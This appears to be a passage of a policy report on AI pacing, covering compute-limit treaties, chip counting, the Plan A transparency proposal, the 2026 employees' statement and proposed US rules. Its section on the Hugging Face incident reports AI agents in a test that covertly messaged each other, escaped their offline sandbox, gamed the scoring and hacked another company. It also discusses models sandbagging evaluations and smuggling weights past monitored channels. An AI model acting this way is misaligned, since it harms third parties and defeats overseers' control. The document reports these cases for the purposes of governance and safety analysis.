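Aguirre writes that AI chips already have the hardware for a first version of his controls, and that phones use similar features to lock themselves after a theft. Scher and colleagues are more cautious, citing a 2024 estimate that controls able to withstand covert tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress. Both claims can be right, because controls that stop a thief may not stop an intelligence agency. Until more secure controls exist, the MIRI draft relies on inspectors at the site or on switching the chips off.

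Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* examined checks that governments could add to existing data centres at short notice. The prototypes would probably slow training very little, because developers could reorganise it to need less communication. Stricter versions could probably delay it by at least a year, unless AI systems are by then inventing new training methods quickly, but nobody had yet built a version that met the required standard. In a later note, Clymer was more hopeful and expected prototypes of some of the stricter versions within months.

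### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Suppose that a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed. A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes

10^24 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^9 chip-seconds,

or about 29,000 days of work for a single chip. About 320 chips could finish it in 90 days, and 16 chips would need about five years. The table shows how this compares with the ease of finding a cluster, as Scher and colleagues judge it.

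| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Power for the chips alone | How easy the cluster is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 70 megawatts | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 7 megawatts | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 700 kilowatts | Unclear |
| 320 | 90 days | 224 kilowatts | Unclear, perhaps difficult |
| 16 | 5 years | 11 kilowatts | Difficult |

The draft's cluster limit of 16 chips therefore makes a forbidden run very slow for anyone who stays below it. Scher and colleagues estimate two years instead of five, because they assume less precise arithmetic and about 10^15 useful operations a second. Even two years is a long time to keep a project secret, and the resulting model would be behind the 2025 frontier.

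The limit gives much less protection against further training of existing models. Sixteen undeclared chips would reach the ceiling for such training, 10^23 FLOP, in about six months, or in ten weeks at the faster speed. Someone could start with a strong model whose weights are public and break the treaty using chips it does not require them to register. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to fall to eight chips, which would double these times but make inspections even harder.

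Aguirre's ceiling is far easier to check than MIRI's lower one. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in 90 days would take about 320,000 chips and 224 megawatts, which no country could easily hide from satellites. MIRI's ceiling leaves a wider safety margin, but governments would need police work, sales records and informers to enforce it, because a cluster of 320 chips costs about $10 million and could fit in an ordinary building.

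### Hidden chips and covert projects

Critics say that compute limits are unenforceable because a country could hide some of its chips, and the available estimates partly support this. Clymer notes that intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden military equipment had a median error of up to 15%, and thinks it would be hard to tell whether China had diverted 5% of its computing power to secret data centres. Clymer also says that Google alone had roughly three million H100-equivalents in late 2025. Five per cent of that, or 150,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than five hours.

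But a single forbidden run of that size would not produce a frontier model. With 2025 methods, 320 chips would need about 124 years to match Grok 4. Inspectors could miss many small clusters and still keep a covert project from catching up, as long as they found the big ones. The 150,000 chips are more worrying, since they could match Grok 4's training run in about three months. To keep each site under 10,000 chips, a government would have to split them among at least 15 sites, each with its own builders, technicians and power supply.

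The main danger is therefore a large state-run project, because a state can control its own police and keep visitors out of military bases. Scher and colleagues think that big secret facilities probably did not exist in 2025. They want a treaty soon partly because governments may build such facilities as they come to see AI as strategically important. They admit that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a hidden project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

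### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also split a training run among clusters that are each too small to require registration. Twenty groups of 16 chips have the same computing power as the 320-chip cluster. The MIRI draft would make this illegal because it treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would have to discover that the groups were connected. The draft also limits the memory in an unregistered cluster and bans research into training methods that would make scattered sites more useful.

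Spreading a training run across small groups of chips becomes much harder as the run grows. To match Grok 4's compute in 90 days, a developer would need about 160,000 chips, or 10,000 groups of 16, even if slow connections between groups caused no delay. It would also have to buy, house and maintain the chips without leaving evidence. Dispersed training is therefore a serious threat to a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but a much smaller one to a limit near the current frontier.

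### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress is a bigger problem for the treaty, because it makes small clusters more dangerous. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, 16 chips could do the work of 320 after about two years and nine months, and the cluster limit would no longer offer much protection. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

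The paper proposes restricting the research itself. According to the paper, home computers could eventually become dangerous if the research continues unchecked, and monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. The technical body could also lower the compute limits immediately for 30 days, but a longer change would need the approval of both the United States and China.

Enforcing the research limits would be much harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work unnoticed on a different approach to AI. The treaty would still cut them off from funding, publication and lawful employment in the field, which would probably slow progress a great deal. But nobody has tested such limits on a field this large.

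AI systems could also do the forbidden research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that just running existing models would not obviously advance superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later, Amodei argued for slowing down on the grounds that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If he is right, inspectors would also have to check what models were being used for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder and more intrusive.

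### What nuclear arms control can and cannot show

Arms control shows that rivals will accept intrusive checks. Under the 1991 START treaty, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visited each other's sites hundreds of times in the first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Governments have also agreed on numerical limits, including a 1974 ceiling of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests.

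States negotiating arms treaties have usually limited only what they could check. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. Scher and colleagues use this example to support registering the largest clusters first, with those above 10,000 chips registered on the first day. It also supports starting with a higher compute cap and lowering it as inspections improve, though a higher cap would leave less room for error.

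India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it to do the same. The treaty can still be useful after four failures, but Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence could be fatal. They therefore want military force as a last resort, and would make a country give up its chips before leaving their proposed agreement. North Korea accepted years of sanctions to keep its weapons, so the threat of sanctions alone might not stop a determined government.

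Chips also make it possible to break a treaty very quickly. A company with three million H100-equivalents already in declared data centres could match Grok 4's training run in about five days if it could use them all at once. Inspectors would see the violation, but sanctions could not take effect in time. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips, which might delay such a violation by a decade or more, but rejected this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. Those switches would have to work even if the host government tried to remove them.

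## July 2026: a plan to make nearly all frontier research public

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Unlike the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which would stop developers from training stronger models, the plan would let training continue, but slowly and in public view. The United States and China would agree to limit the pace of AI development and would inspect each other's data centres. Companies would publish nearly all their research as it happened, keeping only the model weights and some data secret. In the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030.

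The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Plan A is also a year-by-year story, but the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, and "the least bad plan we currently know of".

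Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, had asked companies for less in 2025: public test scores, safety cases and monitored access for outside researchers. Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him about the plan in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). The group estimates a 5 to 20% chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if they do.

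### A slowdown with a rising ceiling

The plan has four principles. Governments would gain time by forbidding companies to run automated AI research at full speed. Companies would publish their research. Other companies and countries would be allowed to catch up, as Kokotajlo expects they would if progress were slower and research were open. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power that the other had added since signing.

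In the story, the two governments halt large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029, then let it resume under a shared cap on capability, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause the increases when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They use vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. If nobody has solved alignment by 2040, the pause continues.

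This pace would be slow only compared with the alternative the group expects. In the story, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37.

The inspections resemble those in the MIRI draft treaty. Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and later equipment would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

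### Destroying new chips if the deal fails

A long slowdown would create an overhang. If the deal broke down, Kokotajlo expects that developers might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as when it was signed. He wants the two countries to be able to return to roughly where they were before the deal.

One method is to give each country a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Another is to build them in third countries, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Either government could then destroy its rival's chips without attacking the rival's territory, which would carry less risk of a world war. The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 deterrence proposal in which states hold back because rivals could sabotage their AI projects.

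Destroying chips would not erase what people had learned. If methods improved at only a fifth of the 2.8-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI estimated in 2024, ten years of progress would still make each remaining chip about eight times as useful for training. Because the research would be public, many more companies could join the new race. One reader worried that the number of companies that might build superintelligence would go from one, Anthropic, to dozens.

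A country might also destroy its rival's chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a detailed critique of the plan, suggests, for example, that China might decide its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does, and that it would gain an advantage if both lost them. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in flight. There is no similar signal for a dangerous leap in AI, so governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree.

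### What leaves a research data centre

Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". To make that possible, the plan separates data centres that serve customers from those used for research.

Inference data centres would run only approved models. Customers could send in any request, but only checked model outputs could come out. All training and experiments would happen in research data centres. Technology companies would still own these, and American and Chinese auditors would make sure each company recorded its work in full. The records would go into three databases.

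- **Opaque internal database.** This holds the model weights, the numbers a model computes as it runs, some training data and some training settings. Nobody can look at its contents, not even the company's own researchers.
- **Transparent internal database.** This holds everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that models write out. Researchers inside the secure site can read it directly.
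- **Transparent public database.** This records everything that goes into or out of the research data centre, including what researchers do there and what members of the public ask for.

Anyone could request material from the transparent internal database, or have an AI search it and write a short report. The material or report would then go into the public database. Members of the public could also buy computing time in the research data centres, run experiments on half-trained models and watch training runs as they happened.

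The plan would limit the total flow of information out of a research data centre to about one megabyte a second. People would bid for a share of this capacity, but everyone could read for free whatever the winning bidders took out.

The public would not see customers' conversations, but inspectors sometimes could. AI systems that do AI research would have to run inside the research data centres under the strictest controls. Operators could run work on robots, chipmaking or engineered diseases elsewhere, but would have to log it. Only models behind the frontier could be run without any records.

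### How long stolen weights would take to leave

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes, if each parameter takes one byte. At one megabyte (10^6 bytes) a second, copying it out would take

10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

Alexander writes that stealing the weights would take decades. That would be right for a thief who had to hide them inside legitimate traffic and could use only 0.1% of the channel's capacity, which would take about 32 years. With 1%, the theft would take a little over three years. Someone who controlled the whole channel would need only 12 days, or six if they compressed the model to half the size. The limit therefore gives auditors time to notice a theft but does not prevent one, and its value depends on how well they can spot hidden data. One reader of the plan pointed out that nobody has measured how much a cheat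 could hide in the monitored channels.

The limit also covers only one route by which weights could leak. Finished weights have to travel to the inference data centres over a much faster connection, so those sites need strong security too. Guards would have to stop people from carrying out storage devices. Rivals could also distil the public models without stealing any weights.

The plan intentionally gives training methods almost no protection. A hundred megabytes of code would take less than two minutes to transfer out.

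### Four degrees of openness

The AI Futures Project compared total research transparency with three less open arrangements. Under filtered transparency, researchers and auditors would work inside a secure site, and the public would see only reports that both governments had approved. Researchers could still go home, taking what they knew with them. Under algorithmic security, researchers could not leave or communicate with anyone outside, and the world would have to trust the auditors confined with them. A shutdown would end large-scale AI research, much as the MIRI draft would.

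| Arrangement | New training runs? | Can the public examine safety cases? | Share of new methods that would leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Yes | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Yes | Partly, depending on what governments remove | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Yes | No | About 14% |
| Shutdown | No | Not needed | No new methods to leak |

The 67% is below 100% because some progress comes from huge training datasets, which are hard to copy. The 47% is high because a researcher can memorise the main idea behind a new method. If these figures are right, keeping research inside a secure site would stop less than a third of the leaks that publication would cause, unless the researchers stayed inside too.

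The group calls the figures very rough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, notes the group's strong forecasting record, and that one author, Ryan Greenblatt, ranked second among 413 entries for AI forecasts in 2025. But the group says its members are not security experts, and the figures don't cover how quickly the methods would leak. That speed matters because a method that leaks after two years helps a secret project much less than one published immediately.

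Suppose methods improve 2.8-fold a year for five years, about 170-fold in all, and the percentages apply to the orders of magnitude gained. A covert project would then get a 31-fold improvement under total transparency, 11-fold under filtered transparency and twofold under algorithmic security. If regulators limited five years' progress to what one year brings today, the project would get a twofold improvement under total transparency and 1.6-fold under filtered transparency. Publishing everything is therefore much less risky if governments also slow the discovery of new methods. Plan A would do this by having companies improve their models mainly with more compute.

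### Why the group fears bad regulation more than covert projects

The group accepts that publication would help covert projects, but recommends it anyway because it thinks badly designed rules are the greater danger. Under the deal, officials would have to decide which abilities are too dangerous, which training methods to ban and whether a company's safety case is sound. If research stayed secret, the only experts with up-to-date knowledge would work for the regulated companies. Rival companies could check each other's work, but they would all have reasons to oppose industry-wide rules. If research were public, university scientists and independent groups could find mistakes too, and courts could judge whether a regulator was acting fairly.

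Publication would also make it harder for a company or government to train a hidden loyalty into a model, since outsiders could follow each step of the training. Anyone trying to break the deal would have to guess what thousands of outsiders might find in the records, rather than outwit a small team of auditors.

An evaluator at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, describes in Planned Obsolescence how hard it is to assess companies that control the information. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to write questions that each had an obvious link to that risk, so it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and companies could remove information before METR shared it more widely. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss the full material. When others could, they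 quickly raised points the group had missed.

This is good first-hand evidence that voluntary access works badly. It is weaker evidence against filtered transparency, because its auditors would work inside the data centres with the backing of two governments. But there would still be few of them, and they could not consult outside experts freely.

The case for tolerating covert projects depends on their having little compute. The group assumes that a Chinese covert project would have the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. The world would have about 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research, so the covert project would have about a 200th of the world's research compute. It could repeat Grok 4's training run in about a month, but by then frontier runs would be far larger.

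Alexander reports that the group expects a covert project to need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead. A reader asked why it would take so long, since in the story the open projects are about a year from superintelligence when the pause begins. The group replied that compute drives progress. For its estimate to hold, cutting compute 200-fold must slow research at least tenfold even while published methods keep arriving, which nobody has been able to test.

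### Would sharing discoveries remove the reward for racing?

Today a company that finds a better method can keep it secret and build a better product than its rivals. If it had to publish the method immediately, it would lose that advantage and much of its reason to look for better methods.

The group's example is "neuralese", AI reasoning in strings of numbers that people cannot read. Current models reason in writing, which helps people notice when a model plans something harmful. Many researchers would like to keep this reasoning readable, but each company has a reason to study neuralese in case a rival uses it first. Under total transparency, a company could see that nobody else was working on neuralese, and would gain little by starting. Under filtered transparency, a company that had started would have a reason to persuade officials that neuralese was safe.

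In the two-company race with prizes of 10 and 2, a company gains 2 by speeding past a slow rival. If sharing research narrowed the gap between the prizes from 8 to 4, the gain would fall to 1. At a harm of 1.5, that drop would change the race from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. But sharing also shrinks the leader's lead, which is why Bostrom expected open science to make developers less careful. Plan A addresses this by having governments set the pace, so that safety does not depend on how far ahead the leader feels. Without those limits, publication could make the race closer while still leaving companies strong reasons to race.

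Revenue would still be one reason for companies to do research. Kokotajlo estimates that automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year. Each company would prefer a rival to pay for the research, but a company that expected a fifth of the market would still get a fifth of the benefit from a shared discovery, which could easily exceed what it spent on the research. Companies might also profit from being first to use a method, even if rivals could start copying it immediately.

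Compute would matter more than it does now, because companies with the same methods would compete on how many chips they had. The group welcomes this, since governments can count chips and, if necessary, destroy them. But companies would then race for chips instead of methods unless governments limited chips too. In the story, governments do this with tradable permits for compute that keep economic growth to one doubling a year.

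Private data would also remain valuable. A reader suggested that companies would turn to research that works only with their own data or specialised hardware. The plan encourages this to some extent, because it would have regulators favour progress that is hard to copy, such as large collections of training tasks, to keep discoveries from reaching covert projects. Rival companies would also find such progress hard to copy, which would give companies a new reason to compete.

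Publication could increase governments' temptation to cheat. A secret military project could use everyone else's published methods without publishing its own discoveries. Only inspections and the threat of retaliation would discourage this cheating.

Researchers also like to publish. A podcast host named Nevin argued that letting them publish at rich companies would attract talent and speed up discovery, as it had at DeepMind and in OpenAI's early years. According to a participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion, Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, found this compelling and accepted that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation. That is a large concession, because a legal limit on new methods is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

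### Objections to publishing the methods

One critic feared that researchers would publish a method so efficient that small groups could build superintelligence on modest hardware. The critic wanted to treat AI knowledge more like nuclear secrets, with American and Chinese officials constantly present in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then know the method and could each use it in secret. Kokotajlo said that restricting what researchers tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to stricter limits if governments had the will to impose them.

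New methods might also make existing models dangerous. If a published technique greatly improved a model whose weights are already public, people could apply it outside the monitored data centres. Plan A would ban the release of more advanced weights, but the ban would not affect copies people already had.

Another reader doubted that governments could slow the discovery of methods by more than half. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about new training data that made its model subtly smarter. By the time American officials had raised the matter with India, European and American companies would have copied the idea. He would rather dismantle the factories and machines that make advanced chips, which governments can see and control. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but noted that a covert project with 100,000 chips would be more powerful if everyone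 else had given theirs up.

The group itself warns that openness could encourage safety research for show. A company might avoid tests that could embarrass it, because it could not hide the results. Outsiders could run many of those tests by buying time in the research data centres, but only if they thought of the tests and could afford the computing.

Publication also cannot be undone, whereas governments could later tighten or relax a secrecy rule. A reader took this as a reason to begin with a plan that governments can amend. Filtered transparency is easier to amend, since officials could release more over time.

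### Whether both governments would accept the deal

Leading companies would lose some of their most valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The METR evaluator would like total transparency but calls it "a very tall order" for these reasons, and expects a weaker system based on outside auditors. The AI Futures Project expects leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the plan.

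The group assumes that China would sign because it was losing the race. According to the critique, this may be wrong because China might not fall further behind, or might not see an American lead of about eight months as a threat to its survival. Kokotajlo replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. His answer shows that one government or the other would usually benefit from a deal, but both have to want one at the same time. Another reader pointed out that a deal good for most Chinese people could still weaken the leaders who would have to approve it.

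The plan also has no set procedure for resolving disputes. In the story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while in use. American regulators want to ban this but Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents argue by phone until they agree. According to the critique, countries would be unlikely to expose their economies to a rival's kill switch without first knowing how they would settle disputes. Kokotajlo replied that openness and mutual deterrence would improve on the current situation even if governments handled disputes case by case, and he invited critics to design something better.

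Others object to the power regulators would have. The policy writer Séb Krier complained that an elite would decide which research to permit. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that the two countries' regulators would ban only egregiously dangerous work, and that the public would see the evidence behind each decision. Publishing the evidence would make abuses easier to expose, but it would not give the public or other countries a vote on the decisions.

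Governments could also use the monitoring equipment for surveillance. By the critique's reading of the plan, data centres that keep no records would be limited to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, about a millionth of the 100 billion that the plan allows for fully recorded use. Kokotajlo said the plan would still work with far more private use and without the ban on releasing weights. He also argued that government surveillance would probably be worse without a deal, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. But the deal would not stop the two governments from dropping the privacy rules and keeping the monitoring.

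### Sharing the model instead of the research

Under internal model transparency, a narrower proposal from summer 2026, a company that started using a model internally would also have to let researchers at rival companies use it. The rivals would send requests to the model over the internet, so they would not get its weights. Companies would not have to publish any research.

Companies want models that are good at coding and AI research partly because those models help build better versions of everything else. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI's staff used Anthropic's coding tool in the weeks before the release of GPT-5. The proposal would have prevented Anthropic from cutting off that access.

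Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has better scientific data. Today Anthropic can use its model to catch up in science. If it had to share the model, DeepMind could combine it with its own data and build a better scientific model than Anthropic could. Each company would then have a reason to let others pay for automating AI research and to spend its own money on advantages it could keep. The rule would work by making recursive self-improvement less profitable, so regulators would not need to decide which models are dangerous.

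Rivals would also be less likely to fall far behind, and could test each other's internal models for safety problems. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used a model that was not publicly available. Safety teams at other companies might have noticed its behaviour earlier if they could have tested it.

The United States could adopt the rule without a treaty. If China joined later, each side would only need to check that its companies could use the same models as the other side's researchers, without inspecting data centres. But a company could offer rivals a weakened version, charge an absurd price, or claim that a model was still in testing and not yet in use. The proposal's author admits that the US government does not yet have the technical staff to check compliance.

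The author also admits that the rule would probably speed up AI progress at first. Companies that had fallen behind could use the leaders' models to rejoin the race, and could distil them unless the rule forbade it. A slowdown is harder to arrange among many companies than among a few. The leaders would still want better coding models because customers pay a great deal for them. Whether progress slowed later would depend on how much current investment comes from the hope of a private research advantage, which nobody has measured.

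## July–August 2026: the AI employees' statement and rules to slow US companies

In early August 2026, about a month after Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposed several rules the United States could impose on its own companies without a treaty. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and more than a thousand AI employees had signed a statement on slowing down.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

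In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The main model was an unreleased research model that ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that got stuck found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store, and then found a way onto the internet. They looked for solutions on other companies' computers, including Hugging Face's.

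METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. Within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat that worked on the whole test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, in case it rejected answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents refused to take part. Another stopped after noting that Hugging Face was outside its task, but carried on when another agent told it to go ahead.

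OpenAI staff had a warning in late May, when they saw agents using a message board. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in on its own, and OpenAI did not connect it to OpenAI's agents until 20 July. OpenAI had not switched on the monitors that read models' written reasoning for these tests. It later found that those monitors would have caught the agents more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This finding rests on OpenAI's own analysis, because METR and Redwood did not examine the safeguards.

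Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Axios reported. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also extended its monitoring, which uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Separately, OpenAI delayed its Astra model because of its hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier company had slowed one of its own models for this reason before. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew the promise in February 2026.

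Opinion inside the companies had begun to shift before the breach. On 4 June Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and called for a way to coordinate a pause. After the breach, employees could point to a real case of agents escaping their developer's control. Their statement appeared a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility.

### What the employees asked for

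*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. It did not call for a slowdown yet, and it proposed no particular limit. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a slowdown, not a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort (Reuters, *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*).

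The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count from the first evening that used LinkedIn to estimate the size of each company's workforce.

| Company | Signatories on 28 July | Share of employees |
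|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Only a small minority of employees signed, though many of the most senior researchers did. Mowshowitz found xAI, now part of SpaceX, conspicuously missing.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took the opposite side the same day, saying that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

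The signatories also disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government stepped in. The number of signatures therefore measures support for preparing a slowdown, which is probably much wider than support for starting one.

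### What the critics said

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement far too mild. Its first sentence says only that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", whereas by his account experts' estimates of the chance that AI destroys civilization range from 2–20% to 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought that far fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded statement.

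Other critics doubted the signatories' motives. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote that the companies "could just stop". OpenAI's two-week pause shows that a company can stop briefly. A long stop is harder, because a company that slows down alone gets the worst result in both versions of the two-company race. A joint stop is legally risky, and Felstead (2025) lists agreements to restrict output among the antitrust concerns that may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety. Companies that sincerely want to slow down therefore still have a good reason to ask for government help.

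Some suspected the leading companies of trying to shut out newcomers. A licence that only a rich company can afford would do this, but a limit that applies only to the most advanced companies would help smaller rivals catch up.

After the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that no "single company working in secret" would solve AI safety and called for defenders to have broad access to AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Wider access would help defenders find flaws, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from leaving their test environment.

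In the two months before the statement, the government had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan reports that officials did this with few rules and little transparency. Controls on releases also come too late in a case like Hugging Face, where OpenAI never intended to release the main model.

### Four rules for American companies

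A week after the employees' statement, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described rules the government could impose. The group had spent less than a week on the proposals and called them tentative. It suggested starting with a pause, the simplest rule, then moving to rules that could work better but are harder to run. It would use either the compute shares or the model-age rule, but not both.

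| Rule | Target | Auditor | Way to cheat | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All improvement of frontier models | Outside auditors who track the company's compute | Stockpile training data for later | Make all compute serve customers or stand idle |
| Compute shares | Compute spent on more capable models | Embedded auditors, plus the public for safety research | Buy data from a supposed customer, or label capability research as safety | Ban such data and publish the safety research |
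| Model-age rule | Models that assist AI research | Auditors who can see what the models are doing | Disguise AI research as other work | Allow few or no exemptions |
| Risk ceiling | Estimated risk of a catastrophe | Several independent assessors with employee-level access | Pressure the assessors to give low estimates | Combine the estimates of several assessors |

Under the pause, companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers, so they could keep selling their existing models but would have no chips left for training. This pause would be easier to check than the one proposed in 2023, because inspectors would only need to see how companies use their compute. The group treats a pause as a stopgap because companies could still prepare data for when it ends, and their engineers could still find cheaper ways to run models.

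### Reserving compute for customers and safety research

The compute-share rule would let training resume on a small scale. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. A company with a million chips could use up to 50,000 of them this way.

OpenAI spent about half its compute on research and training in 2025, so the cut would be large. The group assumes that discoveries from the safety work would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute. Even counting that help, the compute behind capability research would fall from about half of the total to about a tenth.

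Because the rule sets percentages, the company's research compute would grow again whenever it bought more chips. If its total compute grew fivefold a year, as the compute used in frontier training runs has, its research compute would return to its level before the cut after one year. That would still be only a fifth of what the company would have had without the rule, but the government might have to keep raising the minimum shares to keep progress slow.

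A company could also get customers to do its research. A friendly firm could buy access to a model, use it to produce training data, and sell the data back. The company could also train new models on records of its customers' conversations. The rule would ban both practices. The group thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the rule if penalties were harsh, but would prefer to have auditors inside the company.

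It also proposes that the government measure the abilities of internal models and adjust the shares if progress remains too fast. A company might train a model to do badly on these tests. Auditors could look for this by giving the model extra training on AI research tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of the deception.

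### Why the safety research would be public

Regulators would find it hard to decide what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also a better product, and the company knows far more about the work than any official. The AI Futures Project would avoid this problem by requiring companies to publish whatever they do with the safety share.

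As in Plan A, a company that has to publish a method cannot use it to get ahead. A company looking for a way to serve customers at 10% lower cost, for example, would do that research with the 5% it can keep secret and use the published share for work it does not mind giving away. Auditors mainly need to check that the code and results are public.

The group reasons that a company doing capability research on this compute would pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. But the company has to spend the compute on published work anyway, so switching from safety to capabilities adds no expense. It could still profit from capability research that enlarges the whole market or works best with its own data. As a precaution, the group proposes starting the minimum at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raising it to 25% only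 if the published work proved useful for safety.

Publishing everything could also make the safety research worse. A company would avoid using its best code in safety experiments if it had to reveal that code, so researchers might study outdated systems. The group would let companies withhold some code, for instance if it showed how a model was built, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability progress was made public. Each exception would require some of the judgement that publishing everything was meant to avoid.

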